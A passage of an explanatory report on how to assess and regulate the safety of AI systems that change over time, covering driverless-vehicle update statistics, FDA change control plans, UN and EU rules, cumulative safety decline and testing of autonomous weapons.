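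The third possibility causes the difficulty. An almost perfect old version would nearly always drive 69 million miles without a death, so that record does not help rule out this possibility. Ruling it out requires miles driven by the new version.

The number of new miles required depends heavily on φ, the assessor's confidence that the new version is no worse than the old one. If the assessor is certain, the old miles count in full and the new version needs no new miles. At 99 percent confidence, it needs about 19 million. At 80 percent, the paper's figure, taken from a graph, is about 170 million, while the formula gives 177 million.

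The new version needs more than the 69 million miles that the old version needed to support the same claim, because its assessment starts with less confidence that it meets the safety goal. The old version's assessment started with 90 percent confidence. For the new version, the assessor has only 80 percent confidence that it is no worse than the old one, and combining the two figures guarantees only 70 percent confidence that it meets the goal. With a 70 percent starting confidence and no old miles, the formula requires 194 million miles. The old record reduces that by only about 17 million. At 99 percent confidence, the reduction is about 60 million.

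An assessor should use any separate evidence that the new version meets the goal, but cannot transfer the old version's 90 percent to the new one without an argument that the two are alike.

More clean miles with the old version can eventually increase the number of miles the new version needs. With φ at 80 percent, that number falls to a minimum of about 161 million once the old version has driven 358 million clean miles, then rises to about 258 million after 10 billion. Zhao and colleagues describe such a record as "too good to be true". Even cars 100 times safer than humans would probably have killed somebody over that distance, so the old version now looks almost perfect. Being no worse than an almost perfect car is much harder than being no worse than a good one, and in the worst case all the assessor's doubt about the new version applies to the situation where the old version is almost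 perfect.

A fleet is unlikely to drive 10 billion miles without a death, so this will rarely matter in practice. But it shows that a belief like "80 percent sure it is no worse" is incomplete, because it doesn't specify how the confidence would change if the old version turned out to be excellent.

### Where confidence in "no worse" comes from

The p-value of 0.025 from the replay does not mean that version 1.1 is 97.5 percent likely to be no worse. It is also based on all recorded failures, while the claim about deaths depends on a few very rare failures that may not be in the recordings.

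Zhao and colleagues suggest drawing this confidence from simulation before each release and from libraries of old tests. The developer's record would help too. If four of the 50 updates it believed were no worse later proved more dangerous, 99 percent confidence in the next one is hard to defend. By the rule of three, it would take about 300 updates without a bad one to show, with 95 percent confidence, that fewer than one in a hundred is bad. The updates would also have to be similar, since a long run of map corrections is weak evidence about a retrained detector.

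The miles driven without a failure may be weaker evidence than they appear, because the calculation treats each mile as an independent test. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, use a model in which failures can come in runs. A system that fails once in 1,000 tests on average has a 5 percent chance of passing 3,000 tests in a row if its failures are independent. If each failure is followed by another nine times out of ten, that chance rises to 74 percent, because the same average number of failures is grouped into far fewer clusters. Driving failures can cluster like this, for instance when low sun dazzles a camera along a whole street.

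### Carrying evidence to new surroundings

Zhao and colleagues apply the same formula to a car that moves to a new city with its software unchanged. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* develops a version of the formula for changed surroundings in which the assessor also has direct confidence in the car's safety there.

In its example, a driverless car has operated in a city through autumn and winter, and the assessor wants to know how safe it will be in the same city in spring and summer. The assessor makes these assumptions:

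- In each season, there is an 80 percent chance that the car fails in at most one scenario in 10,000.
- There is a 90 percent chance that the car is no more likely to fail in summer than in winter. In support, difficult scenarios make up 9 percent of summer driving and 14 percent of winter driving.
- The car has had no failures so far, and scenarios are independent.
- The software and the rest of the car stay the same.

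The claim is that the car fails in at most one summer scenario in 1,000. Under these assumptions, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios count as much as about 120 failure-free summer ones, which is the ratio of roughly eight to one mentioned earlier. Each further winter scenario adds less, because even a perfect winter record leaves the 10 percent doubt about whether summer is worse.

That doubt is reasonable, because fewer difficult scenarios do not guarantee fewer failures. The car might cope well with rain but badly with low sun or crowds of cyclists. An operator moving from summer to winter instead would have little reason to assume that the new season was no worse.

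The eight-to-one rate comes from a single invented set of beliefs and would change if those beliefs did. It also can't be applied to a software update, because the method covers only fixed software, and extending it to updates is future work. The shuttles have both a new detector and a new route, so their operator would need confidence about both changes. The operator could avoid part of the problem by first running version 1.0 on the new route, or version 1.1 on the old one.

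### Why a falling trend in takeovers is not enough

Some developers prefer to look at the trend across many versions. In road tests with safety drivers, human takeovers usually become rarer as the software develops, and that trend can be extended to forecast takeovers for the next release. In earlier work, Zhao and colleagues fitted standard models of software improvement to 51 months of Waymo's takeover reports and used them to predict later takeovers. They consider such forecasts useful for planning road tests, but not for deciding whether a car is safe.

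A safety driver taking over from the software isn't a reliable sign of danger. Drivers sometimes intervene because the ride is uncomfortable or because they don't trust the car in unfamiliar traffic, and they miss some dangerous moments that end well by luck. They also tend to become less attentive as the software improves. A company judged by its takeover rate has a reason to reduce takeovers instead of accidents.

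More basically, a falling average doesn't mean every update was an improvement. The decision to release depends on the newest version, but all the data behind the trend come from older ones. If the latest retraining made the car more dangerous, the forecast will not change until failures appear.

A dangerous new fault may change the takeover rate too little to notice. Suppose successive versions of the shuttle software needed 8, 4, 2 and 1 takeovers per 1,000 kilometres, so the next should need 0.5 if the trend continues. That version also has a new fault that makes it miss a pedestrian once every 100,000 kilometres. If the safety driver catches every case, takeovers rise only from 0.50 to 0.51 per 1,000 kilometres, and the trend still appears to hold. Without a safety driver, the fault would endanger ten pedestrians per million kilometres, whereas the operator has forecast two injury collisions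 in total.

A trend could still help an assessor choose a starting belief for conservative Bayesian inference. The developer would first have to remove needless takeovers from the data and add the dangerous moments that drivers missed. It would also have to show that its past forecasts, including those made with 99 percent confidence, were right as often as claimed. Zhao and colleagues note that researchers have rarely checked such models at that confidence level.

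## Approving changes over the years

The hypothetical operator is satisfied with version 1.1, but the authority that approved version 1.0 may want to review the new version too. A fleet that runs for ten years could easily receive fifty updates. Vehicles would keep driving with known faults while the authority reviewed each update in full, but if it reviewed none, its approval would soon apply to a version no longer in use.

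Regulators have tried several compromises:

| | Medical devices in the US | Driverless vehicles under UN rules | High-risk AI systems in the EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which changes need new approval? | Those that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, unless an approved plan covers them | Those that affect what the authority approved | "Substantial modifications", which exclude changes fixed in advance |
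| Who judges? | The regulator judges the plan, then the manufacturer judges each update | The authority that granted the approval | An outside body or, for many systems, the provider itself |
| On what evidence? | Tests with pass marks set beforehand | An audit of safety management, a safety case and tests | Technical documents, then monitoring data |
| What happens outside the limits? | A new application | An extended or new approval | A new assessment |

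### Plans agreed in advance for medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evaluates a medical device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely unchanged, as the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains. AI software seldom stays the same, so in 2019 the FDA proposed the predetermined change control plan, in which a manufacturer describes future changes when it first applies. If the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again. Congress wrote the idea into law in December 2022.

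The FDA first issued final guidance on predetermined change control plans for AI-enabled devices in December 2024. That version describes the plan's three parts in detail. The current version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), dates from August 2025.

In the description of modifications, the manufacturer lists the planned changes and states whether people or software will make them, whether every device will get the same update, and how often updates will come. FDA wants a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test. Retraining on more data of the same kind or adding support for another make of scanner may qualify, but a new intended use does not.

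The modification protocol describes how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the software, test it and release the update, and it includes the pass marks for the tests. Developers must not have access to the test data. A manufacturer that plans to use the same test data repeatedly must explain how it will prevent bias, because developers learn something about the data from each result.

The impact assessment sets out the benefits and risks of the planned changes, and how the tests in the protocol will control the risks.

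One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is intensive-care software that sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The manufacturer wants to retrain it to reduce false alarms. Under the plan, false alarms must fall significantly, and sensitivity (the share of unstable patients detected) must stay within a set margin of the original device's.

FDA leaves the figures blank, so suppose the original device detects 900 of 1,000 recorded episodes and the margin is two percentage points. The retrained device misses 20 of those 900 but detects 15 that the original missed, so it detects 895 in total. Its sensitivity is half a percentage point lower, or at most about 1.7 points lower allowing for chance, which is within the margin. If false alarms have also fallen significantly, the manufacturer documents the change, updates the labelling, tells users and releases the new version without asking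 FDA.

Suppose a second retraining loses another half point. This version misses 40 of the 900 episodes the original device caught and catches 30 that it missed. The loss from the original is now one point but could be as much as 2.6, so the update fails. It would have passed if the manufacturer had compared it only with the previous version.

In another variant of FDA's example, the retrained software can predict instability before it begins, and the manufacturer wants to advertise this. The manufacturer must submit a new application, even though the device has improved, because the plan contained no method for testing predictions. Nurses would also have to decide how to respond to a prediction about a patient who still looks well.

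*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update to Fibresolve, a device that helps to diagnose a disease that scars the lungs. The new version had to meet the same overall accuracy targets as the original, but its accuracy for subgroups of patients was compared with that of the previous version. If later updates follow the same rule, accuracy for one subgroup could fall slightly with each update while overall accuracy still meets the targets.

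A manufacturer will probably need a new application if it wants to make a significant change outside its plan, or if it makes a planned change without doing the agreed tests. A device that departs from its plan generally counts as "adulterated" and "misbranded" in law, and FDA can seek a seizure or an injunction.

Few AI-enabled medical devices have these plans. *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) found them for only 43 of 794 AI-enabled devices that FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025, or 5.4 percent. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* gives a much higher share for 2024 alone, 28 of 168 devices, or 16.7 percent. The two counts are hard to reconcile because they would leave only 15 plans for 2023 and 2025 combined, so the studies probably counted differently.

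The public can't always see what a plan contains. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that 90 percent of the 43 plans had a public list of modifications, 83 percent had a public protocol and 72 percent had a public impact assessment. The figures don't measure the quality of these parts.

### UN rules for driverless vehicles

UN Regulation No. 185 covers passenger and goods vehicles with automated driving systems, so it would apply to the invented shuttles in a country that adopts it. According to the United Nations, the regulation will take effect when its objection period ends in late January 2027, unless more than a fifth of the treaty's member countries have objected.

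A companion regulation, Global Technical Regulation No. 26, falls under a separate 1998 treaty that the United States has joined. The regulation does not bind anyone directly. Each country is expected to start bringing some or all of it into national law, or to explain why it cannot, according to *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), a notice from NHTSA, the American road-safety regulator.

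Both regulations require the manufacturer to have a safety management system, meaning the people and procedures for finding and controlling risks, as well as a safety case and evidence from simulation, track and road tests. Neither relies on a single performance figure, as the law firm Sidley observed of the draft in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). The January draft required vehicles to drive at least as well as a competent and careful human, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*.

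The UN deals with software updates mainly through an older rule, Regulation No. 156. Before each update, the manufacturer has to check whether it affects anything that an authority approved. If it does, as a retrained pedestrian detector probably would, the manufacturer normally has to return to the authority, which can extend the approval or ask for more tests. Software identification numbers let an inspector see which approved software a vehicle carries. GlobalAutoRegs summarises a proposal to align the update rules for lane keeping and driver assistance with Regulation No. 156.

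The authority that grants an approval has most of the power. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Switzerland asked at a January session whether one paragraph on authorities' powers also applied to countries that merely accept another country's approval, and the British representative said it did not. A town could therefore depend on the judgement of an authority abroad. That authority may lack clear instructions. In September 2026, a British paper listed requirements in Regulation 185 that have no provision for assessing them, and assessments that match no requirement.

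Some governments want fewer repeat approvals. A Dutch paper from October 2026, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, proposes regulating how a manufacturer manages its data, training, testing and changes, instead of requiring a new approval for each updated model. Repairs would reach the road sooner, but a manufacturer with good procedures could still release a bad version without any authority checking it first.

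That month, Japan raised a related difficulty with "end-to-end" systems, in which one AI model does the whole driving task, from recognising objects to deciding what to do. Investigators struggle to reproduce such a system's errors or find their cause. Updates would also be harder to approve, because without a separate pedestrian detector, the manufacturer can't show that it changed only pedestrian detection.

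### The EU's AI Act

In the United States, a specialised agency decides how medical software may change. *Regulating radiology AI medical devices that evolve in their lifecycle* (2024) explains that the EU's general law on AI covers high-risk systems that keep learning, including many medical devices.

Under the AI Act, a substantial modification is a change that the provider did not plan in the original assessment and that either affects compliance with the Act's requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. Such a change requires a new assessment. For systems that keep learning, changes do not count as substantial if the provider specified them in advance and described them in the technical documents for the original assessment. This resembles FDA's plan, but the Act gives less detail about what the provider must write down. A hospital that substantially modifies a high-risk system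 takes over the provider's legal duties.

Providers must also monitor their systems after sale. They need a written plan for collecting and analysing data throughout a system's life, and must use the data to check that the system still complies.

The Act of 2024 set compliance dates of August 2026 for most stand-alone high-risk systems and August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to as late as December 2027 and August 2028, so a manufacturer should check the current legal text before planning around them.

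Most of these duties do not apply directly to road vehicles, which have their own EU approval rules. Those rules, published on EUR-Lex, require manufacturers to document that an automated driving system poses no unreasonable risk during its lifetime.

### How small losses add up

If the invented town's authority accepts any update whose injury rate is at most 5 percent higher than the previous version's, ten updates could raise the rate by 63 percent (1.05 to the tenth power is 1.63). The shuttles would then have 3.3 injury collisions per million kilometres, up from 2.0 with version 1.0. By the ninth update, they could already be worse than the town's average driver, even though every update passed.

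Service data would not show the individual steps of the decline. It would take about 70 years of data from the twenty shuttles to distinguish a rate of 1.6 from 2.0, as calculated earlier, and more than a thousand years to distinguish 2.1 from 2.0.

Medical statisticians call this gradual decline "bio-creep". It can happen even if the authority allows no update that makes the system worse, because tests sometimes pass harmful updates. If each test has a 5 percent chance of passing a harmful update, and the manufacturer submits ten of them, the chance that at least one gets through is 40 percent.

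*Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2019) compared approval rules in simulation. Bio-creep occurred regularly under rules that did not limit the overall error rate. Two rules that did limit it kept bio-creep under control and still approved most of the useful updates.

The simplest remedy is a fixed baseline, as in the FDA's patient monitor example. If the authority compares every version with version 1.0 and allows a 5 percent margin, the tenth update has the same limit as the first. But a fixed baseline becomes too lenient once the software improves. If version 1.5 has halved the injury rate, version 1.6 could double it and still match version 1.0. The operator should therefore also compare each update with the best earlier version.

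American law fixes the baseline for comparison only for a time. On one common route to the market, a manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to an existing one. If the existing device has a change plan, the manufacturer must compare its own device with the version from before any changes under that plan. But once FDA has cleared the changed device in a later application, that device can become the new baseline, so small losses could still accumulate from one full review to the next.

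A cumulative budget instead limits the total loss of safety across all updates. Suppose the authority allows the shuttles' injury rate to rise by 10 percent in total. An update that could raise the rate by 5 percent uses about half of that. To fit in ten updates, the operator would have to show that each raises the rate by at most about 1 percent, which takes roughly 25 times as many test encounters as showing a limit of 5 percent. In response, the operator might bundle many changes into a few large updates, which would make faults harder to trace. The authority should also keep separate budgets for different groups, so that a fall in passenger injuries can't offset a rise in cyclist injuries.

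With periodic full requalification, the operator repeats the whole process every few years, including the hazard analysis, the exposures and the forecast, and judges the result against an absolute standard. This can reveal a weakness that every version shares, which no comparison between versions would show. Full requalification takes too much work to repeat after every update, so the operator still needs a baseline or a budget between requalifications.

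Some test results will be too uncertain to justify either approval or refusal. *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (2026) deals with a similar problem for an AI analyst that judges one study after another while its methods keep changing. The analyst can pass a study to a human expert instead of deciding. An authority could likewise send doubtful updates to outside reviewers, who might ask for more tests.

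### What ages without an update

Even with no updates, the invented shuttles and their surroundings would slowly change, so the evidence that supported their approval would apply less well. A knock that turns a camera by one degree shifts the apparent position of an object 30 metres away by about half a metre. Lenses get scratched and brakes wear. If the council makes a street one-way, the map is wrong until somebody corrects it. New traffic appears, such as the rental scooters mentioned earlier.

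Suppliers also make changes. A camera maker may replace an image chip but keep the same part number, or a telephone company may switch off the network that the shuttles use to call for help. According to GlobalAutoRegs, British officials have considered letting suppliers get separate approval for a driving system that several vehicle makers could use. This would avoid repeated assessments, but the officials warn that suppliers might withhold information and that legal responsibility could become unclear.

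A system's errors can become more harmful as people's habits change, even if its error rate stays the same. Nurses who once checked every patient each hour may come to wait for the monitor's alarm. The monitor still misses the same share of patients who need help, but each of them now goes unnoticed for longer.

The standard of comparison also changes over time. Suppose ordinary cars in the town get better automatic brakes, and the average driver's injury rate falls by 7 percent a year, from 3 per million kilometres to below 2 in the sixth year. A shuttle service whose rate stayed at 2.0 would then no longer be safer than the average driver.

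Ageing also weakens the statistical protection against bio-creep. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) points out that earlier methods for limiting mistaken approvals work only if the data come from the same conditions throughout. If patients or hospitals change, mistaken approvals may exceed the promised rate.

One practical answer is to give each piece of evidence a review date, and to name events that would bring the review forward. For the invented shuttles, the list might include:

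| Evidence | Review at least every | Review sooner if |
|---|---|---|
| Camera alignment | month | a shuttle hits a kerb or gets a new camera |
| Map | week | the council changes a road |
| Exposures | year | a school, large shop or scooter rental opens |
| Recorded encounters used for replay | two years | the cameras change |
| Human injury rates | two years | the police change how they record crashes |

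### Records, rollback and retirement

To investigate a collision, the operator needs to know what the shuttle was running. A configuration record lists each shuttle's software version, map and sensor calibration for each day, and the approval that covered them. The FDA similarly asks manufacturers how they will track harmful events by update, and how users will know which version produced a given device output.

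Several versions will often be in service at once. If five of the twenty shuttles get version 1.1 and the rest keep version 1.0, the operator can compare the two in the same weather and traffic. But the five shuttles together drive only 250,000 kilometres a year, and at the old rate they would have one injury collision every two years. Medical devices can have even more versions, because FDA allows a plan to include different updates for different hospitals. If a hundred hospitals each have their own version, each version has on average only a hundredth of the service experience. Users may also be able to refuse an update, so a nurse who moves between wards could use two monitors that respond differently to the same patient.

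Rollback means returning to an earlier version after a bad update. FDA asks manufacturers whether they have a plan and criteria for it. For the invented shuttles, version 1.0 was written for the old door sensor and nobody has tested it with the new one, so the operator should do so before releasing version 1.1. Rollback also brings back old faults and security holes, and it can't help if the fault is in both versions or in the map. In those cases, the operator may have to suspend the service or close part of the route.

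The operator will eventually have to retire the shuttles, and it should decide in advance what would trigger this, such as a supplier ending security updates or a failed requalification. Otherwise it will be tempted to extend the service one year at a time, especially if the town has cancelled the bus that the shuttles replaced. The operator should keep the records after retiring the shuttles, because injured people may still have claims and the next fleet's assessor will want to know how accurate the old forecasts were.

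### Approving changes that nobody has made yet

The strongest argument for approving changes in advance is speed. Suppose a fault in the invented shuttles causes one extra injury collision per million kilometres. If the authority takes six months to review the repair, the expected number of extra injury collisions during the wait is 0.5. For a fleet a hundred times larger, it is 50. *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation* warns that review could similarly delay improvements to surgical software. Dabek and colleagues call the low use of change plans a possible "missed opportunity" to improve devices.

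The main objection is that the approver has to judge changes before they exist, so it can examine the method and the pass marks but not the result. After approval, the manufacturer tests its own update, decides whether it passed and files the evidence. When the manufacturer next applies for approval, it must summarise the updates, but FDA does not intend to review again whether each one was adequate.

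The FDA partly accepts this objection. It recommends limiting each plan to a few specific changes, and says it would find most changes to a device's stated uses hard to assess in advance. These limits may also explain why few manufacturers write plans. Many companies can't write one because they don't know exactly what they will change until they have seen the service data.

The objection is stronger for generative AI, which produces text or images instead of choosing from a fixed set of answers. As of April 2026, FDA had authorised more than 1,250 AI-enabled devices but no generative ones, according to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), which leaves open whether the current system can handle them. One difficulty is that manufacturers may use another language model to judge the answers and choose the best update. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026)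 notes that FDA's guidance sets no validation thresholds for such judges, and proposes that people independent of the judging model evaluate the chosen update clinically. FDA's 2026 discussion paper suggests retesting modified devices against benchmarks, but doesn't specify what evidence an update chosen by an AI judge would need.

Approval in advance makes most sense for narrow changes with a clear measure of success. The authority could reasonably agree now to let the operator adjust the sensitivity of the shuttles' door sensor, within stated limits, after 10,000 test closings without a trapped strap or finger. It should not agree now to a new end-to-end driving model, whatever the pass marks, because nobody knows which tests such a model would need. For urgent repairs outside the plan, the authority could offer a quick provisional approval for a few shuttles and complete its review while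 they run.

### Dynamic certification

The FDA's plans mostly keep a device's use fixed and let its software change. The proposal by Bakirtzis and colleagues mentioned earlier, which they call "dynamic certification", would also let an authority keep revising its list of approved pairs of uses and contexts.

The evidence comes from three stages of testing. In early-phase testing, engineers build a simple model of the system and look for failures before much of the real system exists, when changes are still easy to make. In transitional testing, they put the system into difficult real or realistic situations under close supervision to find where it stops working. In confirmatory testing, the system does its real job within the approved pairs, with heavy monitoring at first. Engineers can return to an earlier stage whenever the results justify it.

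The model contains unknown probabilities, which the engineers can vary. In the drone example introduced earlier, these include the chance of losing the wireless connection and having to land. Suppose, with invented figures, that the drone crosses ten blocks, loses its connection with probability p in each, and finds a delivery robot underneath in one landing out of 50. The chance of hitting a robot is then roughly

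10 × p × 1/50 = p/5

If the authority accepts one such accident per 1,000 deliveries, p must be at most 1 in 200. A suburb where p is 1 in 1,000 passes. A city where p is 1 in 50 has four times the permitted risk, so the authority refuses it. If a telephone company later installs more masts and p falls to 1 in 400, the authority can approve the city without starting again. It can also withdraw its approval for the suburb if the connection there gets worse.

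Bakirtzis and colleagues compare this with the way the FDA approves drugs, first for limited uses and then for wider ones. They acknowledge that the procedures can't simply carry over to software, but see them as proof that gradual approval can work. The analogy supports widening the uses of a fixed product, but it is less helpful for software updates, because a drug's molecule stays the same as its uses widen.

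The calculation is also only as accurate as the model. The drone model represents a city as a grid of squares and leaves out wind, birds and people. Bakirtzis and colleagues argue that a system that behaves dangerously in such a simple world is unlikely to be safe in the real one. This justifies rejecting a system that fails in the model, but one that passes may still be unsafe, so they also require real-world tests.

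Dynamic certification can also weaken regulators' independence. It involves them in design decisions from the start, and a regulator who helped to choose a design may be reluctant to reject it later. Having one team advise on the design and another decide on approval would reduce this risk but require more staff. A small authority might not have enough people for two teams on every system it oversees.

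Withdrawing permission is likely to be harder than granting it, because by then passengers and companies depend on the service. But an authority can withdraw permission for one context and keep it for others, much as Bakirtzis and colleagues propose. California did this when it barred Waymo's cars from freeways but not from city streets. An authority can make such decisions easier by stating, when it approves each context, what evidence would make it withdraw the approval.

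## Military systems and the duty to foresee a weapon's effects

Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires whoever decides on an attack to judge beforehand how much civilian death, injury and damage it "may be expected to cause". They must not attack if that harm would be excessive in relation to the military advantage they anticipate, and they must cancel or suspend the attack if this becomes apparent only later. The protocol also bans attacks with weapons whose effects cannot be limited as the law requires.

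The legal test is what a commander could reasonably have expected with the information available, so an attack that harms more civilians than forecast isn't automatically unlawful. But a commander who uses an autonomous weapon has to make that judgment before knowing exactly what it will hit, or when. The commander therefore depends on someone's forecast of how the weapon will behave, and that forecast may describe an earlier version of the software.

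### When an update makes a weapon new

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires member states to determine whether international law would prohibit the use, in some or all circumstances, of each new weapon they develop or acquire. The article doesn't define "new". The United States signed the protocol but never ratified it, and reviews weapons under its own rules.

According to the Defence Ethics Committee's *Avis sur l'intégration de l'autonomie dans les systèmes d'armes létaux*, France repeats the legal review of a weapon in service when its functions change enough to put the earlier legal opinion in doubt. Such changes can come from replacing obsolete parts, adding innovations or revising doctrine, so a new way of using the same software can require another review. The International Committee of the Red Cross took a broader view in its 2006 guide to weapons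 reviews, which also covers any weapon modified after passing a review.

The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) quotes Directive 3000.09, the American rule for autonomous weapons, on when changes require more testing. After the first operational tests, testers must check that each change has not degraded critical safety features. A new "operating state", such as a new firing mode, needs its own tests, and a change in how the weapon moves between states may require testing the whole system again.

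Suppose a navy protects a harbour with a system that looks for explosive uncrewed boats and fires at them without asking anyone. The harbour, like the shuttle town, is invented. Three updates might be treated like this:

| Update | French legal review | Red Cross guide | US testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security patch | Probably none | Review, read literally | Check of safety features |
| Retrained boat detector | Only if it puts the earlier opinion in doubt | Review | Check of safety features |
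| New mode for firing at crewed boats | Review | Review | Tests of the new mode as well |

The retrained detector is the difficult case because its stated function is still to recognise attacking boats, but retraining can replace old mistakes with new ones, some of which may involve fishing boats. Lawyers can't tell from a description of the update whether this has happened. A workable rule would be to test both versions on recorded encounters and repeat the legal review if the new version makes new mistakes about civilians.

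### What the French committee asked for

The committee, whose members include officers, lawyers and academics, distinguishes fully autonomous lethal weapons from lethal weapons with some autonomy. It calls a weapon fully autonomous if its makers have programmed it to change its own operating rules beyond the original limits and to act without a commander's assessment of the situation. The committee agrees with France's decision to renounce such weapons.

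A partly autonomous weapon may identify and engage targets only within limits that a commander has set. The limits for each mission must include the goal, the area, the time, other constraints and the rules of engagement. The weapon must never operate without such limits or be able to override them. The chain of command must explicitly approve any new limits, however urgent the situation.

Commanders may change a weapon's mission, but the 2021 opinion requires a controlled technical and operational process for changing its domain of use. In the invented harbour, a commander could tell the system to guard the fuel dock instead of the pier, but could not move it to a river full of ferries without that process.

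The committee calls for validation before a weapon enters service and throughout its life cycle, covering both how well the weapon performs and how the forces use it. It also wants reports from operations to reach technical and legal authorities as well as military units, so that the lawyers who approved a weapon learn how it behaved. If a weapon learns from experience, the committee prefers to postpone further learning until people can validate the data. It warns that new functions can let a weapon do things that commanders haven't planned for and crews haven't trained for.

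These recommendations set no thresholds. The committee doesn't say how many mistakes should reopen a validation, or how often to repeat it.

The committee's later opinion on military AI in general, *Avis sur l'usage des technologies d'intelligence artificielle par les forces armées*, goes a little further. It says testers should check each system for defined uses and repeat the checks as the system and its uses change, at intervals that suit the stakes. The effort should be proportionate to the expected benefits and risks. The committee also wants the type and circumstances of errors recorded in both tests and operations, and says it is crucial to be able to retrain a system on real data. It adds that soldiers should learn to notice when an AI function has degraded and keep the skills to fight without it.

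In the later opinion, the committee also argues that an AI technology is not itself a weapon, so no treaty can ban it as one. But some military uses of AI may have effects that nobody can limit, and the law of armed conflict already prohibits such uses.

### American testing after acceptance

Traditionally, the Pentagon tested a weapon in separate stages and assumed it would stay the same once deployed. The Department of Defense's guidebook instead describes a "continuum" in which testing starts with early prototypes and continues after the weapon enters service. The guidebook acknowledges a conflict between speed and quality, which gets worse when updates arrive weekly or even daily.

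They expect most future autonomous systems to need testing after acceptance too. Testers would monitor the system in service, run realistic exercises, and use red teams, whose job is to make the system fail. But such testing requires staff, may interrupt operations, and produces sensitive data.

Task-based certification approves a system for one task at a time, much like the 2016 licensing proposal. The harbour system might first get approval to report suspicious boats, then to fire at uncrewed boats in open water. Testers could withhold approval for the crowded inner harbour indefinitely. The guidebook acknowledges that judging how well a system handles complex decisions can be subjective.

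They also recommend performance growth curves, which extrapolate a system's improvement. Suppose the harbour system makes 20 wrong decisions in its first 100 hours of trials and 40 in its first 400 hours. Quadrupling the hours has doubled the errors, so a common type of curve gives

total errors after T hours = 2 × √T

The slope of this curve, 1/√T, is the current error rate. After 400 hours it is one error every 20 hours, and after 1,600 hours it should be one every 40. The forecast assumes that engineers keep fixing faults at the same pace and conditions don't change. According to the guidebook, most such models don't account for changes in the environment, so the curve wouldn't reflect the effect of an enemy starting to jam the radar after 500 hours.

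Hazard analysis before testing can also find problems that safety reviews miss. The guidebook describes a team that applied STPA to an uncrewed aircraft controlled by a neural network, after the mandatory safety reviews but before the test flights. The team found 50 more safety-critical issues and made 49 changes to the flight-test procedures. One concern was that the manoeuvre for safely handing control back to a human might itself be unsafe.

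The guidebook is only advice, but the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which covers realistic testing under operational conditions, is binding on the department. It requires each programme to decide in advance what will trigger new tests after fielding. Testers must detect drift in the data and support both monitoring and the ability to return to an earlier version or a safer mode. They must also keep an independent set of test data that developers never see, include unfamiliar cases in it, and enlarge it over time.

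The manual excludes reinforcement learning and generative AI because the department considered its methods for testing them immature. These are two of the most active areas of AI, so the exclusion is a serious gap.

The department has since had fewer people to do this work. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office that issued the manual to cut its staff by roughly half, to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior executive.

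Meanwhile, the department is trying to field weapons faster. Williams (2026) reports in *Under new management* that Hegseth created a new manager for all unmanned offensive and defensive systems. Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* that guidance on writing military software with AI took effect in September. Vincent (2026) describes a November memo meant to reform the lengthy approval process for counter-drone weapons in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*. In December, Vincent (2026) reported deadlines for a command that Hegseth had proposed two months earlier, in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*.

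If more weapons and updates arrive while the independent test office stays small, each will probably get less outside scrutiny before use, even if none of these changes lowers testing standards.

### Forecasting against an opponent

Military forecasts usually rest on much less experience than forecasts for road vehicles. If the harbour system has fired 30 times without hitting a civilian boat, its error rate could still be as high as about one in ten, by the rule of three. Exercises add data, but the people playing the enemy follow safety rules and usually a script.

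Secrecy makes the shortage of data worse. Town shuttle operators could pool their injury records, but armed forces rarely publish records of a weapon's failures, and an ally that uses the same weapon may never hear of them. Outside researchers can't check a navy's figures the way insurance researchers checked Waymo's.

The biggest difficulty is that exposures depend partly on the enemy. Suppose the harbour system misses 2 percent of ordinary attack boats in tests and 30 percent of those disguised as fishing boats. The navy expects one attack in twenty to use a disguise, so its forecast is

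0.95 × 2 percent + 0.05 × 30 percent = 3.4 percent

Once the enemy notices which boats get through, it disguises all of them, and the system misses 30 percent. The software hasn't changed, and both test results were correct. The 3.4 percent average was useful only while the enemy didn't know about the weakness.

The navy responds by setting the system to classify fishing boats as attackers more readily. About 200 fishing boats pass each day. At the old setting, the system misclassified one in 100,000, or about one every 500 days. At the new setting, it misclassifies one in 1,000, or about one every five days. The enemy's disguise has made the weapon a hundred times more dangerous to civilians, even though their behavior has not changed. A commander who still relied on the old forecast would greatly underestimate the expected harm.

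Reweighting can handle a change like this only if somebody has tested disguised boats and can guess how common they will become. Good-Turing estimates are also unreliable here, because an enemy deliberately looks for new situations. Guided searches for such situations made driverless-truck software crash when ordinary runs had not. An enemy has less control than a tester with a simulator, but it can learn from each failed attack and may capture a weapon to study.

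Red teams can look for ways to defeat a system before an enemy does. The Department of Defense's guidebook recommends repeating this search as testers learn more about the system, but warns that their assumptions about an adversary may not match real threats. For example, a team that considers only disguises will not test whether an enemy could use up the system's ammunition by sending fifty cheap decoys.

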